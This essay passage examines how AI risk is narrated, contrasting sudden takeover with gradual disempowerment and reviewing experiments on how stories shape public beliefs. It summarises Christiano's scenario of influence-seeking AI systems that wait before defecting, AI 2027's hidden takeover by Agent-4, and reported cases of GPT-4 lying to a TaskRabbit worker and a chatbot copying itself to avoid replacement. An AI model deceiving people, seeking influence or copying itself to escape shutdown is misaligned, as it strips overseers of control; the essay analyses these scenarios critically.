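Lifland's own median for the time from automated coder to superintelligence was two years, with about a one-in-five chance that it would take more than ten. He told AXRP that slower takeoffs were plausible but harder to analyse, and that they felt less pressing because people could address them later. This is a sensible way to choose a research topic, but it means that researchers, like screenwriters, have reasons besides likelihood to write about sudden futures. Kulveit and colleagues would dispute that people could act later, since they expect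 people to lose influence along the way.

### Slow change that ends in a break

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) begins by rejecting the stereotype of a powerful, malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise, and tells two other stories instead.

In Christiano's first scenario, which he calls "going out with a whimper", AI becomes very good at achieving whatever people can easily measure, such as fewer reported crimes rather than less crime, or more wealth on paper rather than more control over resources. Companies, police forces and legislators use AI to improve their numbers, which gradually stop reflecting what people thought they measured. The police reduce complaints, eventually by suppressing them. Investors own shares in increasingly profitable companies and try to do some good with the money, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded.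 Many people sense that something is wrong, but their campaigns for reform are badly aimed, and countries that slow down fall behind. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone badly wrong.

In Christiano's second story, "going out with a bang", training produces some systems that seek influence, because performing well in training is a good way for them to gain it. They need not hate anyone; Christiano compares them to corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. For years they make themselves useful. Eventually society depends so heavily on automated systems that it couldn't recover if many of them failed together, and the influence-seekers no longer gain anything by cooperating. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack then sets off the first failures, which cause others. Christiano adds that a society that is good at fixing small failures may never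 have a medium-sized one that would alert people to the danger.

The insurer shows how the two stories fit together. After twelve years of unfilled vacancies, it has about 10,000 clerks, half the original number. Suppose they have handled only unusual claims for years, and one Monday the software stops paying anybody. Newspapers would record the date, but a similar failure twelve years earlier would have meant a bad week and a lot of overtime. A film that began on that Monday would be right about the break but would leave out the twelve years of change that made it so serious.

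Christiano also describes a version with no visible catastrophe, in which military leaders give an order one day and no person or machine carries it out. The scene would work well in a film, but it shows people discovering a loss of control that had already happened.

So Christiano's account offers people who defend dramatic plots a turning point that doesn't require a mastermind. His support is conditional, since he says he doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. He also says that if AI progressed fast enough, his expectations would look more like the stereotype he rejected at the start.

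### Revolt and the social singularity

Jedlička criticises gradual scenarios for a different reason. He thinks both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. were right to bring politics and economics into the discussion of AI risk, but that they left out most of the ways people respond to changes they dislike. In both accounts, he argues, every feedback loop makes the danger worse. Real societies also have loops that counteract change. For example, layoffs can anger voters, which leads to laws that limit layoffs.

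Jedlička describes several mechanisms that could redirect a gradual decline, one of which is how people interpret events. If enough customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. In the same way, he argues, whom the public blames for a round of layoffs may matter more than whether AI really caused them.

Shared interpretations can then lead people to act together. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry, facing a bloc of people who have lost jobs or independence to it. He sees early signs in hunger strikes, attempts to spoil training data and the 2023 strike by Hollywood writers. Many of the threatened workers are highly skilled and may find it easier to organise than earlier generations did. They are much the same people as Myerson's networkers, who in the gradual scenarios lose, among other things,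 their influence inside large organisations.

People could also split over AI in their private lives. Some will grow attached to AI companions and defend them. Others will feel that the machines are restricting their freedom and will resist, a response psychologists call reactance.

Countries may also diverge. Early decisions can fix a technology's path for generations, as Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 did by settling a dispute between railway companies over track width. The European Union, with its stronger worker protections, may absorb the shock of job losses better than the United States, while China's government can control both the technology and what people hear about it. Jedlička therefore considers a uniform, worldwide loss of influence unlikely. Christiano's first story contains a possible answer, that competition puts any country that holds back at a disadvantage.

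Jedlička's main proposal is a "social singularity". The technological singularity is a hypothetical threshold beyond which AI improves explosively. A social singularity is a break in society that people cause because they expect that threshold. Their response must become powerful enough to redirect how companies develop AI or how governments control it, so ordinary protest doesn't count. The break could come years before the technology arrives, or prevent it from arriving at all.

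*AI 2040*, a later scenario by the *AI 2027* team at the AI Futures Project, describes something close to a social break. The American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 because of what they expect AI to do. The team offers this delay as a recommendation, not a prediction. Even in this future, only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. A social break could therefore prevent a machine takeover and still leave most people without jobs.

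Some evidence weighs against expecting a strong public reaction soon. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, which checked *AI 2027* in August 2026, named public concern as the forecasters' biggest error. The survey they had chosen showed no movement, although they thought AI had plainly become a bigger topic and wondered whether they had picked the wrong survey. Jedlička could reply that revolts often surprise even the people who take part in them. This is true, but it makes his view hard to test, because a decade without a revolt would be consistent with it. He admits he has no systematic method for turning his mechanisms into scenarios.

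### What the machine-breakers achieved

Jedlička's historical examples are the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the early 1830s, in which farm workers attacked threshing machines. They show that people threatened by machines may organise and fight, but also that they may be defeated. Parliament made machine-breaking a capital crime in 1812, soldiers helped to suppress the Luddites, and the textile industry went on mechanising. After the Swing Riots, courts had some rioters hanged and hundreds more transported to Australia. Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of such episodes was often short-lived.

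The farm workers did rather better than this suggests. Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, the historians Jedlička cites, found that many farmers were slow to bring the threshing machines back. So a revolt can delay a technology even when the authorities defeat it. Still, the Luddites and the Swing rioters are weak evidence about how often machines provoke revolts, because historians write books about riots but seldom about trades that shrank as workers retired. An estimate of how often displaced workers rebel would have to include the trades that shrank without a revolt.

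### Smooth decline as a story

Jedlička's criticism is awkward for people who object to dramatic fiction. A society that declines steadily, without a struggle, until nobody can do anything about it is also a story, with a mood, a moral and stock images. Kasirzadeh uses the image of a frog in slowly heating water, although real frogs usually try to get out, and Christiano's "whimper" echoes a line by T. S. Eliot. A writer who leaves out the hero, the villain and the turning point is still making choices about the plot, and each choice needs evidence.

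Lifland told AXRP that a forecaster who always writes down the most likely outcome will end up with a future that is far too calm. If there is a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens, the forecaster will write "nothing" every month, even though the chance of at least one such event over 30 months is about 60%. He thought *AI 2027* probably contained too few strange events, though adding more would have given critics more to attack.

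The same arithmetic applies to gradual exclusion over twenty years. If the chance of a revolt, a financial collapse or a major change of policy were 3% a year, the chance of avoiding all three for twenty years would be about 54%. At 5% a year it would be about 36%. These rates are invented, and a break might have little lasting effect. But anyone who predicts an uninterrupted decline needs to explain why no break would happen in all that time.

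Forecasts of a fast takeover can have the same gap. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says its dates apply only if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, which assumes that governments don't slow it down. This condition makes the forecast clearer but leaves out the kind of resistance Jedlička has in mind.

### Why protest might come too late

Defenders of the gradual view have an answer to Jedlička, and part of it was published before he wrote. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the longer version of their argument, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues ask whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it. "Not necessarily," they reply, because companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the profit on influencing politics and public opinion.

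They also argue that protest works mainly because employers and governments need the protesters, and that AI would reduce that need. AI could replace the soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd, and it might let a government predict and prevent unrest.

The insurer's clerks would lose bargaining power as the software improved. If they all went on strike in the first year, the company could hardly settle any claims. Suppose that the software can settle half of all claims unaided by the twelfth year and nine in ten by the twentieth. A strike in the twentieth year would be a nuisance the company could wait out, yet the clerks and their children would probably be angriest then, when the losses were largest. The farm workers of 1830 were in a stronger position, since farmers still needed them for the harvest.

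Jedlička's best reply is his own concept, because people who act on what they expect can act while employers still need them. Hollywood writers did this in 2023, striking while studios couldn't make films without them and winning limits on the use of AI in their contracts. It is much less certain whether less organised workers could do the same.

Another possible reply is that people keep their votes when they lose their jobs. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper about liability for AI agents, says that people can look to politics for protection because they will retain the power to vote and to regulate AI. Pensioners offer some support for this, since politicians court them even though they have no labour to withhold. But pensioners live in states that depend on other people's work and taxes. Kulveit and colleagues have in mind a state that depends on hardly anyone's work or taxes, where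 elections continue while AI systems advise the politicians, draft the laws and carry them out. No country has been in that position, so neither side can point to a real case.

### Speed, visibility and intent

Much of this disagreement comes from treating three separate questions as one: how fast the change happens, whether people can see it, and whether anyone means it to happen. The scenarios combine the answers in different ways:

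| Scenario | Speed | Visibility | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden AI takeover | About a year from automated coding to superintelligence | Few notice the loss of control; the attack comes over two years later | An AI system plans it |
| Whimper | Slow | A vague sense that something is wrong | Nobody intends the outcome |
| Bang | Slow build-up, rapid end | Obvious at the end | Many systems seek influence, without a shared plan |
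| Social singularity | Possibly abrupt | Obvious | Many people act on purpose, often against each other |
| Flash crash of 2010 | Minutes | Obvious almost at once | Nobody intends the outcome |
| The insurer's vacancies | Twelve years | Hard to see from any one office | No manager intends the total |

In films, the turning point is usually fast, visible and intended by a villain. Evidence for one of these features is easy to mistake for evidence of the others. For example, evidence that AI could improve very quickly doesn't show that anybody would see it happen. Displaced workers may riot even if their trade declined gradually, so a riot doesn't show that the trade collapsed suddenly.

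How sudden a change looks also depends on how often somebody checks. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* points out that a loop of self-improvement could go fast without strictly being a discontinuity, because each step makes the next one easier. Progress that looks smooth in an engineer's daily measurements might look like a jump to a minister who gets one report a year.

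People can also see the danger, suspect a culprit, and still not stop. In *AI 2027*, the committee hears the case against Agent-4 but votes to carry on because the evidence is inconclusive and a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

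## The view that dramatised warnings are worth their cost

Some people who accept most of the criticism of the three conventions would use them anyway, because they think nobody responds to a danger spread over 200 offices and twelve years until a storyteller ties it to a particular person and date. In *AI 2027*, the committee chooses badly, but it has a choice to make because a whistleblower has given people a suspect to argue about, whereas nobody calls a meeting about the insurer's unfilled vacancies. A film that misrepresents the chief executive might still help the clerks more than an accurate personnel table that nobody reads.

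### Why forecasters write stories

Writers of scenario fiction about AI mostly give a different reason for writing it. *AI 2027* says that predicting superhuman AI is impossible, like predicting a third world war, but that trying is still worthwhile because describing the whole scenario makes forecasters notice questions they had missed. It compares this to the US military gaming out a conflict over Taiwan.

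AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* gives the example of a proposal to retrain displaced workers, on the grounds that workers in earlier transitions moved into new jobs. A writer who puts this into a story about AI that does all knowledge work has to say which jobs people move to, whether there are enough of them, and how soon AI researchers solve robotics and automate those jobs too. The project's team had a similar problem with its own drafts. It wanted the United States and China to agree in the story to pause AI development, then realised that much of the technology for checking compliance didn't exist yet, so it added a crash programme earlier in the story to build it.

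These benefits go to the writer even if nobody else reads the scenario, and they don't require a villain. But the project also says that scenarios are more engaging and easier to understand than abstract arguments, which matters more for a public warning. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, which has long warned about superintelligence, praises the scenario's dramatic language. He considers its deadly ending the only realistic one, so he has a clear reason to want people to keep reading.

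AI Futures Project admits that readers can't tell which details the writers are confident about, that debates can get stuck on minor points, and that the detail may make the writers themselves overconfident. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by people at the AI company Mechanize, adds that parables can stand in for evidence and are hard to rebut.

### One girl or three million children

Most of the evidence that an individual's plight moves people comes from research on charity. In 1987 the public gave more than $700,000 to "Baby Jessica", a child who had fallen into a well in Texas. Psychologists call this readiness to help a particular person the identifiable-victim effect.

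*Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) tested whether a story about one child raises more money than statistics do. At a university in Pennsylvania, the researchers paid people $5 to complete a survey, then gave them a letter from the charity Save the Children and an envelope for donations. Some letters described Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and included her picture. Others gave figures, such as the more than three million children affected by food shortages in Malawi. People who read about Rokia gave $2.83 on average, and people who read the figures gave $1.17.

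The researchers then tried to make people more consistent. Some participants read a short lesson before seeing the charity's letter, explaining that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. Gifts to Rokia fell to $1.36, while gifts in response to the figures hardly changed, at $1.26. In another experiment, adding the figures to Rokia's letter cut the average gift from $2.38 to $1.43. These results are discouraging for anyone who hopes to correct a dramatic film by adding accurate statistics before the credits.

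Small and colleagues suggest that identified victims may be a "second best" solution. Money for Baby Jessica could have saved more lives elsewhere, but without children like her, people might give less overall. The case for Maureen's film is much the same.

Later experiments have mostly failed to find the effect. Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018), in *The elusive power of the individual victim*, pointed out that Rokia's letter, unlike the other one, had a picture, told a story instead of listing facts, explained how the money would help and dealt only with a child. They ran two experiments, with 924 and 1,085 people. In the second, they kept the wording the same except that they replaced Rokia's name with "girls across the East African country of Kenya". Neither experiment found a significant difference in feelings, donations or support for government aid. The comparison isn't exact, because their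 participants pledged money they might win in a draw, whereas Rokia's donors already had the dollar bills.

FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records one attempt to repeat the original study. The replication failed, with an estimated effect of 0.000. The psychologist Gilad Feldman, who worked on it, has listed other recent results, which include a few weak positive ones but also a reanalysis of earlier studies that put the average correlation at 0.002 after adjusting for publication bias.

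Describing a particular person may still change what people feel. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* reports that details about a particular child made readers more emotional but mostly did not make them more willing to donate. In one experiment, a personal letter from a child's parents moved readers more than a description of a hospital's work, but made them less willing to give.

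Charity is an imperfect comparison because donations can't restore people's bargaining power. Hart and colleagues describe earlier research in which individual cases made people less willing to support a public remedy. Shanto Iyengar found that Americans supported welfare more after seeing the extent of poverty than after hearing about one poor person. In another study, a news story about many threatened polar bears won more support for climate policy than a story about one bear. The 2018 experiments didn't find this pattern either, so it may be just as fragile. But if it is real, Maureen's film could make viewers care about her while making them less likely to vote for measures that would help the other clerks.

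### Stories about one's own life

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent experiment with a system that helps people write stories about their own lives under a different policy. Participants first answer questions about their circumstances, which the system uses to write an opening, predict how events would affect them and sketch a plot. They then continue the story, and whenever they pause, the system suggests a few words that they can accept or ignore.

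The first of two experiments, with 1,007 Americans, was about science funding. Participants spent about six minutes writing about needing a specialist and learning that the first appointment was 14 months away because the government had cut grants for training specialists. In the second experiment, with 894 people, participants imagined a day when a cyberattack had disabled satellites. In each experiment, one comparison group read an expert-written vignette on the same subject, and another used the same system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

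Participants then reported how close the risk felt to their own lives and what they thought of policies on it. The table gives the advantage of the personal stories in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary:

| Outcome | Compared with | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness | Expert vignette | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
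| Policy attitudes | Expert vignette | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes | Unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

If the answers follow a bell curve, an advantage of 0.36 means the average co-writer felt closer to the risk than about 64% of the people who read the vignette. The effect on closeness was almost the same in both experiments, but the effect on attitudes was much larger for satellites.

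Ashkinaze and colleagues think this is because people had already made up their minds about science funding. It had received about 30 times as much news coverage, and the attitudes of participants who knew more about it barely changed. The study didn't test this explanation directly, and the two experiments measured attitudes with different questions. If the explanation is right, personal stories could work quite well for gradual exclusion, which most people haven't heard of, but less well for job losses from AI, which they often read about.

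Neither story was about AI, and neither needed a villain. No one person causes the 14-month wait, and although someone must have attacked the satellites, participants could write about their failed card payments without meeting the attacker. The results therefore support giving a warning a protagonist, but they don't show whether a villain would help. Both stories also begin with an event on a particular day, an advantage that a writer describing unfilled vacancies wouldn't have.

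Many participants said the satellite story had shown them how much they relied on services they never thought about. A version for the insurer's towns might ask parents to write about a daughter looking for her first office job in year ten. The parents might discover that they had been counting on vacancies that would no longer exist by then.

One participant complained that the satellite story was "a bit too doomsday to be believable". The 14-month wait helped some people picture the problem but gave others a specific claim to reject. In the science-funding experiment, about 13% of those who explained what hadn't worked said they had focused on their own predicament and lost sight of funding as a policy.

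The experiments measured attitudes immediately after the writing, so nobody knows how long the effects lasted. They also compared the whole system with only one vignette per topic. The science-funding vignette was about a girl whom a new therapy had cured of cancer, so that test compared a frightening story about the reader with a hopeful one about a stranger. Ashkinaze and colleagues warn that someone could use the same method to make an invented risk feel close.

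### What a villain costs

Defenders of dramatic warnings might reply that a villain, unlike a victim, can provoke anger. Small and colleagues cite an experiment in which people felt angrier at an identified wrongdoer than at an unidentified one, and the anger made them more punitive.

Anger at a person tends to produce demands about that person. An audience that hates Haddow will want the company to dismiss him, which wouldn't bring back the jobs. The clerks might gain more from a tax on AI, part ownership of the machines or a rule that gave employees votes on the company's board, but all of these are difficult to build a last scene around.

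The film would still be worth making if it won more support for a tax on AI than an accurate report would. Suppose, with invented figures, that the report reaches 10,000 people and persuades one in ten, or 1,000, to support the tax. The film reaches five million people and moves one in fifty, or 100,000, to act. Of these, 95% only want Haddow's resignation, but the other 5,000 support the tax, five times as many as the report persuaded.

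The film therefore does more good if the other 95,000 do no harm. But they might treat the resignation as a victory and stop pressing for change, or a minister with time for only one bill might choose one on executives' bonuses. The defence depends on whether the wrong remedy makes the right one less likely, which probably varies from case to case.

### Scary stories from the laboratory

Stories can also cast a machine as the villain. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, an essay from April 2026, argues that well-known accounts of AI experiments leave out what the humans did. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has told audiences that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle that keeps out bots, and lied to the worker that it had poor eyesight. According to the transcripts, researchers had told the model to hire someone,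 given it an account, a false name and a credit card, and communicated with the worker on its behalf.

The essay's other main example is a lecture by the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who described a chatbot that copied itself to another server to avoid being replaced. Transcripts from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems, show that researchers had instructed the chatbot to achieve its goal "at all cost". Hinton told the magazine that he had relied on a paragraph in a document from the AI company Anthropic.

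Both retellings leave out the researchers, as the insurance film leaves out the 200 managers, so a program that was following instructions appears to be scheming. The essay suggests that AI companies benefit from such stories because a frightening product sounds powerful.

Hinton replies that a survival instinct isn't necessary. He argues that any sufficiently intelligent system that can set its own subgoals will realise it has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell disagrees, arguing that a person who goes to fetch a coffee doesn't first try to accumulate all the world's resources. But she accepts that a system with access to someone's bank account could have catastrophic effects even if it was only playing a role.

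Mitchell's concession supports much of the warning. Businesses often give software single-minded goals, so it is only partly reassuring that the chatbot was following orders. An accurate warning would be about what companies ask their systems to do, which is also more useful to know about a machine-driven economy, but it would have been less likely to shock a television audience. Critics make mistakes too, and Quanta Magazine had to correct its description of how humans guided the model in the TaskRabbit test.

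Adapting a story can make it more realistic. For example, AI in Context changed parts of Sable's story to bring the AI closer to existing systems.

### What a date costs

A specific date makes a warning memorable, but people may stop believing the warning once the date passes. Harms foresaw this problem for *AI 2027* in his MIRI essay, noting that forecasting markets put the most likely time for human-level AI around the end of 2027, but their median was 2031. That median means the chance of its arriving by the end of 2027 is below one half, so a writer who sets the story in the most likely year should expect it to look premature. Harms predicted that people would look back on the scenario as too fast, and he wished the warning about this had been more visible than a footnote.

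The backlash began before 2027. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objects to substantial errors in several news articles, including a *Guardian* article with a headline about an expert who "delays" the timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity.

The scenario may turn out to be nearly right and still look like a failed prediction. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* estimates that events are moving at 70% to 90% of the predicted speed. At that pace, superintelligence would arrive between spring 2028 and early 2029 instead of in December 2027. The forecast would still be impressive, but in January 2028 most people would notice only that the year in the title had passed.

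Giving a date works even less well in warnings about gradual exclusion. Suppose campaigners announce that office work will end in the insurer's twelfth year. When that year comes, the company still employs about 10,000 clerks and hires another 470. The campaigners would be right that office work is declining, but the new recruits would have good reason to ignore their next warning.

AI Futures Project writes several scenarios with different starting conditions to try to reduce the risk of fixing on one future. This should help careful readers, but it also means newspapers can quote dates from more scenarios.

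## Whether stories change what people believe about AI

People who blame dramatic films for misleading audiences and people who would use them as warnings both assume that a film can change what its audience believes. If it can't, Maureen's film does neither harm nor good. Experiments partly support this assumption. A single story can shift certain opinions by a few points on a hundred-point scale, at least when researchers ask right afterwards, but many of the opinions they measured didn't move. Most of their questions weren't about how quickly or how visibly people might lose their place in a machine-driven economy.

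### Films about robots

In 2018 the political scientists Kevin L. Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether science fiction makes Americans hostile to autonomous weapons, which could kill without a human making the decision. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots", and opponents of a ban accuse the campaigners of scaring people with film plots. Young and Carpenter, who describe the experiment on the political science site Good Authority, gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of hit films and series and asked which they had seen. Half answered before giving their views on the weapons, so that the films were fresh in their minds, and half answered afterwards. The researchers also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed people's answers. Neither the reminder nor the label made a significant difference overall.

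People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they were asked about films first. Only the question order was randomly assigned, so the link between watching science fiction and opposing the weapons is a correlation. When people explained their fears in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical reasons.

Young and Carpenter suggest that films about evil AI have no measurable effect on the views of people who aren't fans. Their experiment can't quite show that, because a reminder is much weaker than a film and most Americans already have some idea of what the Terminator is. If everyone in the sample had absorbed the same picture years earlier, comparing the two halves wouldn't reveal the films' effect. Good-story bias is supposed to build up over a lifetime of viewing, so this result doesn't rule it out. Almost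 no result from a single session could, which makes the bias hard to test.

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues showed each of 56 participants, all recruited from introductory social science classes, a whole film. Twenty-nine watched *Robot and Frank*, in which an ageing jewel thief with a failing memory makes friends with his service robot, and 27 watched a film about a man who says he is building a time machine. *Robot and Frank* gave its viewers a clearer idea of what a robot carer could do, by a full point on a five-point scale, and the difference was almost as large two weeks later. But they were only 0.16 points more willing to use such a robot, with a margin of error of about half a point either way.

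Appel and colleagues emphasise an indirect route. Viewers with a clearer idea of the robots were more likely to feel that robot care fitted their principles, and people who felt this were more willing to use it. The experiment shows only that the film gave viewers a clearer idea of the robots. The other links are correlations between answers on the same questionnaire. With only 28 people in each group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was at least about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which is large. It could easily have missed a moderate effect on willingness.

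The result about clarity fits Wei Dai's argument that fiction is most useful for introducing people to new ideas. Someone can learn what a robot carer is from a story without wanting one. A film about unfilled vacancies might likewise teach people what gradual exclusion looks like, whatever they decided to do about it.

### Frightening articles in 2026

Those experiments took place before ChatGPT's release in 2022, when most participants could have encountered a capable talking machine only in fiction. People can now compare the films with their own experience, which could make them harder to persuade.

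Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, recruited Americans online between January and May 2026 and analysed 815 responses. Most participants read several pages of neutral articles about either chatbot technology or recommendation systems, in one of two versions. In the chatbot articles, for example, participants read either that nobody fully understands how the models "think" or that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading.

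The humanlike wording had little or no effect. In particular, it didn't make readers noticeably more willing to hold the AI itself responsible when something went wrong. Writers who want their audience to see a machine as a villain apparently have to do more than use verbs like "think".

A separate group of 97 people read three articles about catastrophic dangers from AI, including a warning that it might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they were more pessimistic about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. Their answers about whether AI would replace human workers barely changed. Hou and colleagues calculate that the data on this point were about seven times as probable if the articles had no effect as if they had one. The result on whether people might lose control of AI was inconclusive.

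This part of the experiment had no comparison group, because the researchers included it mainly to check that opinions could change in one session. They also asked different questions about safety testing and loss of control before and after the reading, always in the same order, so some of the apparent change in confidence could come from the difference in questions. The answers about society and work are more reliable, since people answered the same questions both times. Those two results suggest that a frightening text can lower someone's general opinion of AI without changing what they expect to happen to jobs. A film about clerks might have more effect on those expectations, because the articles were not stories and several of the questions about work concerned doctors and teachers.

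### What the audience blames

For the insurer's clerks, general opinions of AI matter less than beliefs about what is causing the losses. In *How anecdotal accounts in news and in fiction can influence judgments*, Strange and Leung (1999) studied beliefs about the causes of a different social problem, dropping out of high school. They gave 95 people either no story or one of two stories about a teenager who was planning to drop out. One story focused on the problems of his inner-city school and the other on his emotional troubles and lack of motivation. Those given a story read it as either news or fiction.

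News and fiction both influenced what readers thought was causing teenagers to drop out of school across the United States, and what they thought would solve the problem. The stories also affected how urgently readers wanted politicians to deal with education and health care. Readers generalised from a story partly because it reminded them of things they had lived through or seen in the media. As Yudkowsky feared, people evidently drew conclusions about the real country even when a story was called fiction.

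This experiment bears most closely on the dispute about villains and structures, and it offers some support to people who defend fiction. Both stories had the same kind of protagonist, a boy about to leave school, but one directed attention to an institution. So the screenwriter could perhaps keep Maureen in the film and blame the way the company fills vacancies. But the experiment is 27 years old, and its 95 participants were split into five groups (two stories, each under two labels, and no story), with only about twenty people in each. It also had no villain, since the boy in the second story was mainly harming himself.

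Skurka, Niederdeppe and Winett point out in *There's More to the Story* (2020) that research on persuasive stories has long concentrated on outcomes for individuals. A typical aim would be to get a smoker to quit, which is easier to measure than a change in what someone thinks of the tobacco industry.

The best evidence about economic beliefs comes from experiments with television contests. In shows such as *Shark Tank*, where small-business owners ask investors for money, an ordinary person who has worked hard for years wins a life-changing deal in one evening. The shows have a protagonist and a turning point, though they aren't fiction. The political scientist Eunji Kim, in *Entertaining Beliefs in Economic Mobility*, tested their effects on 763 people online in 2016. In 2018 she tested another 203 in a truck with two viewing rooms, which she drove to markets and summer festivals in New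 Jersey and Pennsylvania. Participants watched less than five minutes of either a contest or a programme about a badly behaved dog.

The contests strengthened people's belief that anyone who works hard can get ahead. The increase was 5.5 points out of a hundred online and 6.8 points in the truck. Online, it was 15 points among Republicans and about one point among Democrats. The clips seem to have mainly strengthened a view that some viewers already leaned towards.

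Kim also surveyed 3,004 Americans. After she adjusted for income, politics and many other differences, people who regularly watched six or more of these shows scored four points higher on the same kind of belief than people who watched none. They also gave more credit to ambition, talent and hard work when explaining why some people get further ahead. But they gave about as much weight as anyone else to outside causes, including family wealth and automation. This fits poorly with the claim that a protagonist makes audiences forget the system.

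Kim thinks these shows help to explain why around 70% of American adults still see the country as a land of opportunity, even though the share of children who grow up to earn more than their parents has fallen by more than 40%. But her figures suggest that television explains only a little of this. In the survey, 72% of people watched at least one of the shows. Even if watching had raised every viewer's belief by the full four points, average belief would be only about three points lower without the shows.

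A small average effect could still matter to some people. Columbia Magazine's *How Reality TV Oversells the American Dream* reports that Kim's research also links such programmes to viewers overestimating their own prospects. A school-leaver who expects hard work to be enough might blame herself when no insurer replies to her applications, and never ask how many posts the insurers had left unfilled.

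### What the audience wants to do

Stories also offer remedies, and one common remedy is revolt. Jones and Paris (2018), in *It’s the End of the World and They Know It*, ran three experiments on dystopian fiction, mostly using *The Hunger Games*, in which a teenage girl becomes the symbol of an uprising against a cruel government. Participants read a passage from the novel and watched scenes from the film. They then used a slider from 0 (never) to 100 (always) to show how far they thought various actions were justified "if a government is perceived as unjust". These are the average answers from all three experiments, with 550 people:

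| Action | After *The Hunger Games* | No story |
|---|---|---|
| Civil disobedience | 73 | 74 |
| Property damage | 34 | 28 |
| Cyber-attacks | 34 | 30 |
| Violent protest | 27 | 21 |
| Armed rebellion | 27 | 20 |

The figures are positions on a slider, so the increase for armed rebellion doesn't mean that an extra 7% of people supported it. Most participants were still much closer to "never" than "always".

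Jones and Paris checked whether violence alone could explain the result. In the second experiment, some people watched violent scenes from the *Fast and Furious* films, which have no political theme, and their answers didn't change significantly. In the third, some people read and watched real news about protests in Thailand in 2013 and 2014. Jones and Paris reported on Good Authority that the news had little effect, and that people who had seen *The Hunger Games* were more willing to justify violent rebellion than those who had seen the news.

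The third experiment's results are weaker when the comparison is with people who saw nothing. *The Hunger Games* raised the answers for violent protest and armed rebellion by about five points each, which could be chance with around 155 people. Jones and Paris also used statistical tests that looked for a change in only one direction, which makes it easier for a result to count as significant.

Jones and Paris found no sign that dystopian fiction makes people give up on politics. Average trust in politicians was 39 out of 100 after *The Hunger Games* and 37 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. So participants seem to have adopted the heroine's remedy more than the gloom of her world. If films about AI work the same way, audiences might leave slightly more willing to fight whoever the film portrayed as responsible. That would slightly strengthen Jedlička's case, since stories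 about revolt could make the social break he describes more likely. But Jones and Paris think fiction is very unlikely to send people into the streets without other causes, such as widespread grievances.

Their question also concerns a government that people already consider unjust, whereas the insurer's clerks first have to realise that anything is happening to them. A film could make its audience much more willing to confront a tyrant without making them any better at noticing that a job has been left unfilled.

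### Who watches science fiction

Surveys can cover years of viewing, unlike a single laboratory session. In 2022, Brewer and colleagues and Nader and colleagues separately found links between watching science fiction and people's views of AI. In Brewer and colleagues' survey, viewers tended to be more in favour of the technology, which may seem surprising because films often show machines trying to kill people.

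A survey of 1,015 American adults in February 2024 found a similar pattern for two technologies that don't exist yet: copying human minds onto computers and making other planets habitable. People who watched more science fiction were more supportive of both, although films and series often show them going badly wrong. Following science and technology news was linked to support at least as strongly.

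Frightening films might make technology more attractive. *The Lawnmower Man*, a 1992 horror film about virtual reality, is supposed to have increased enthusiasm for developing it. But people's existing interest in technology could also lead them both to watch science fiction and to support new inventions, which would produce a correlation even if the films had no effect. Suppose that of 100 technology enthusiasts, 80% watch science fiction and 70% support AI, while of 100 other people, 20% watch it and 30% support AI. If watching makes no difference to support within either group, 62 of the 100 viewers support AI, compared with 38 of the 100 non-viewers, a gap of 24 points.

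Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing people who match on traits such as age, income and politics, as the 2024 survey did. It's harder to adjust for a lifelong love of gadgets, and the researchers acknowledged that the influence could run in either direction or both. It would help to follow the same teenagers for ten years and see whether those who watched more science fiction changed their views more than others who started with the same views.

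By contrast, heavy viewers in Young and Carpenter's study tended to oppose autonomous weapons. The findings are compatible, because someone who knows a lot about technology may like chatbots and dread armed drones. Together, they mean it is too simple to say that science fiction makes people either fear AI or like it.

Another weakness of the 2024 survey is that it asked how often people watched science fiction but not what kind. A person who watches only robot uprisings gets the same score as one who watches slow dramas about work just as often. Even a perfect estimate of science fiction's effect from such a survey wouldn't show whether heroes, villains and turning points contributed to it.

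### An experiment on sudden and gradual stories

No study found so far gives some people a story of sudden economic exclusion and others a story of gradual exclusion, then measures what they expect to happen. Ashkinaze and colleagues used a fairly similar method with co-written stories, but they compared ways of telling a story, not the speed of the events in it.

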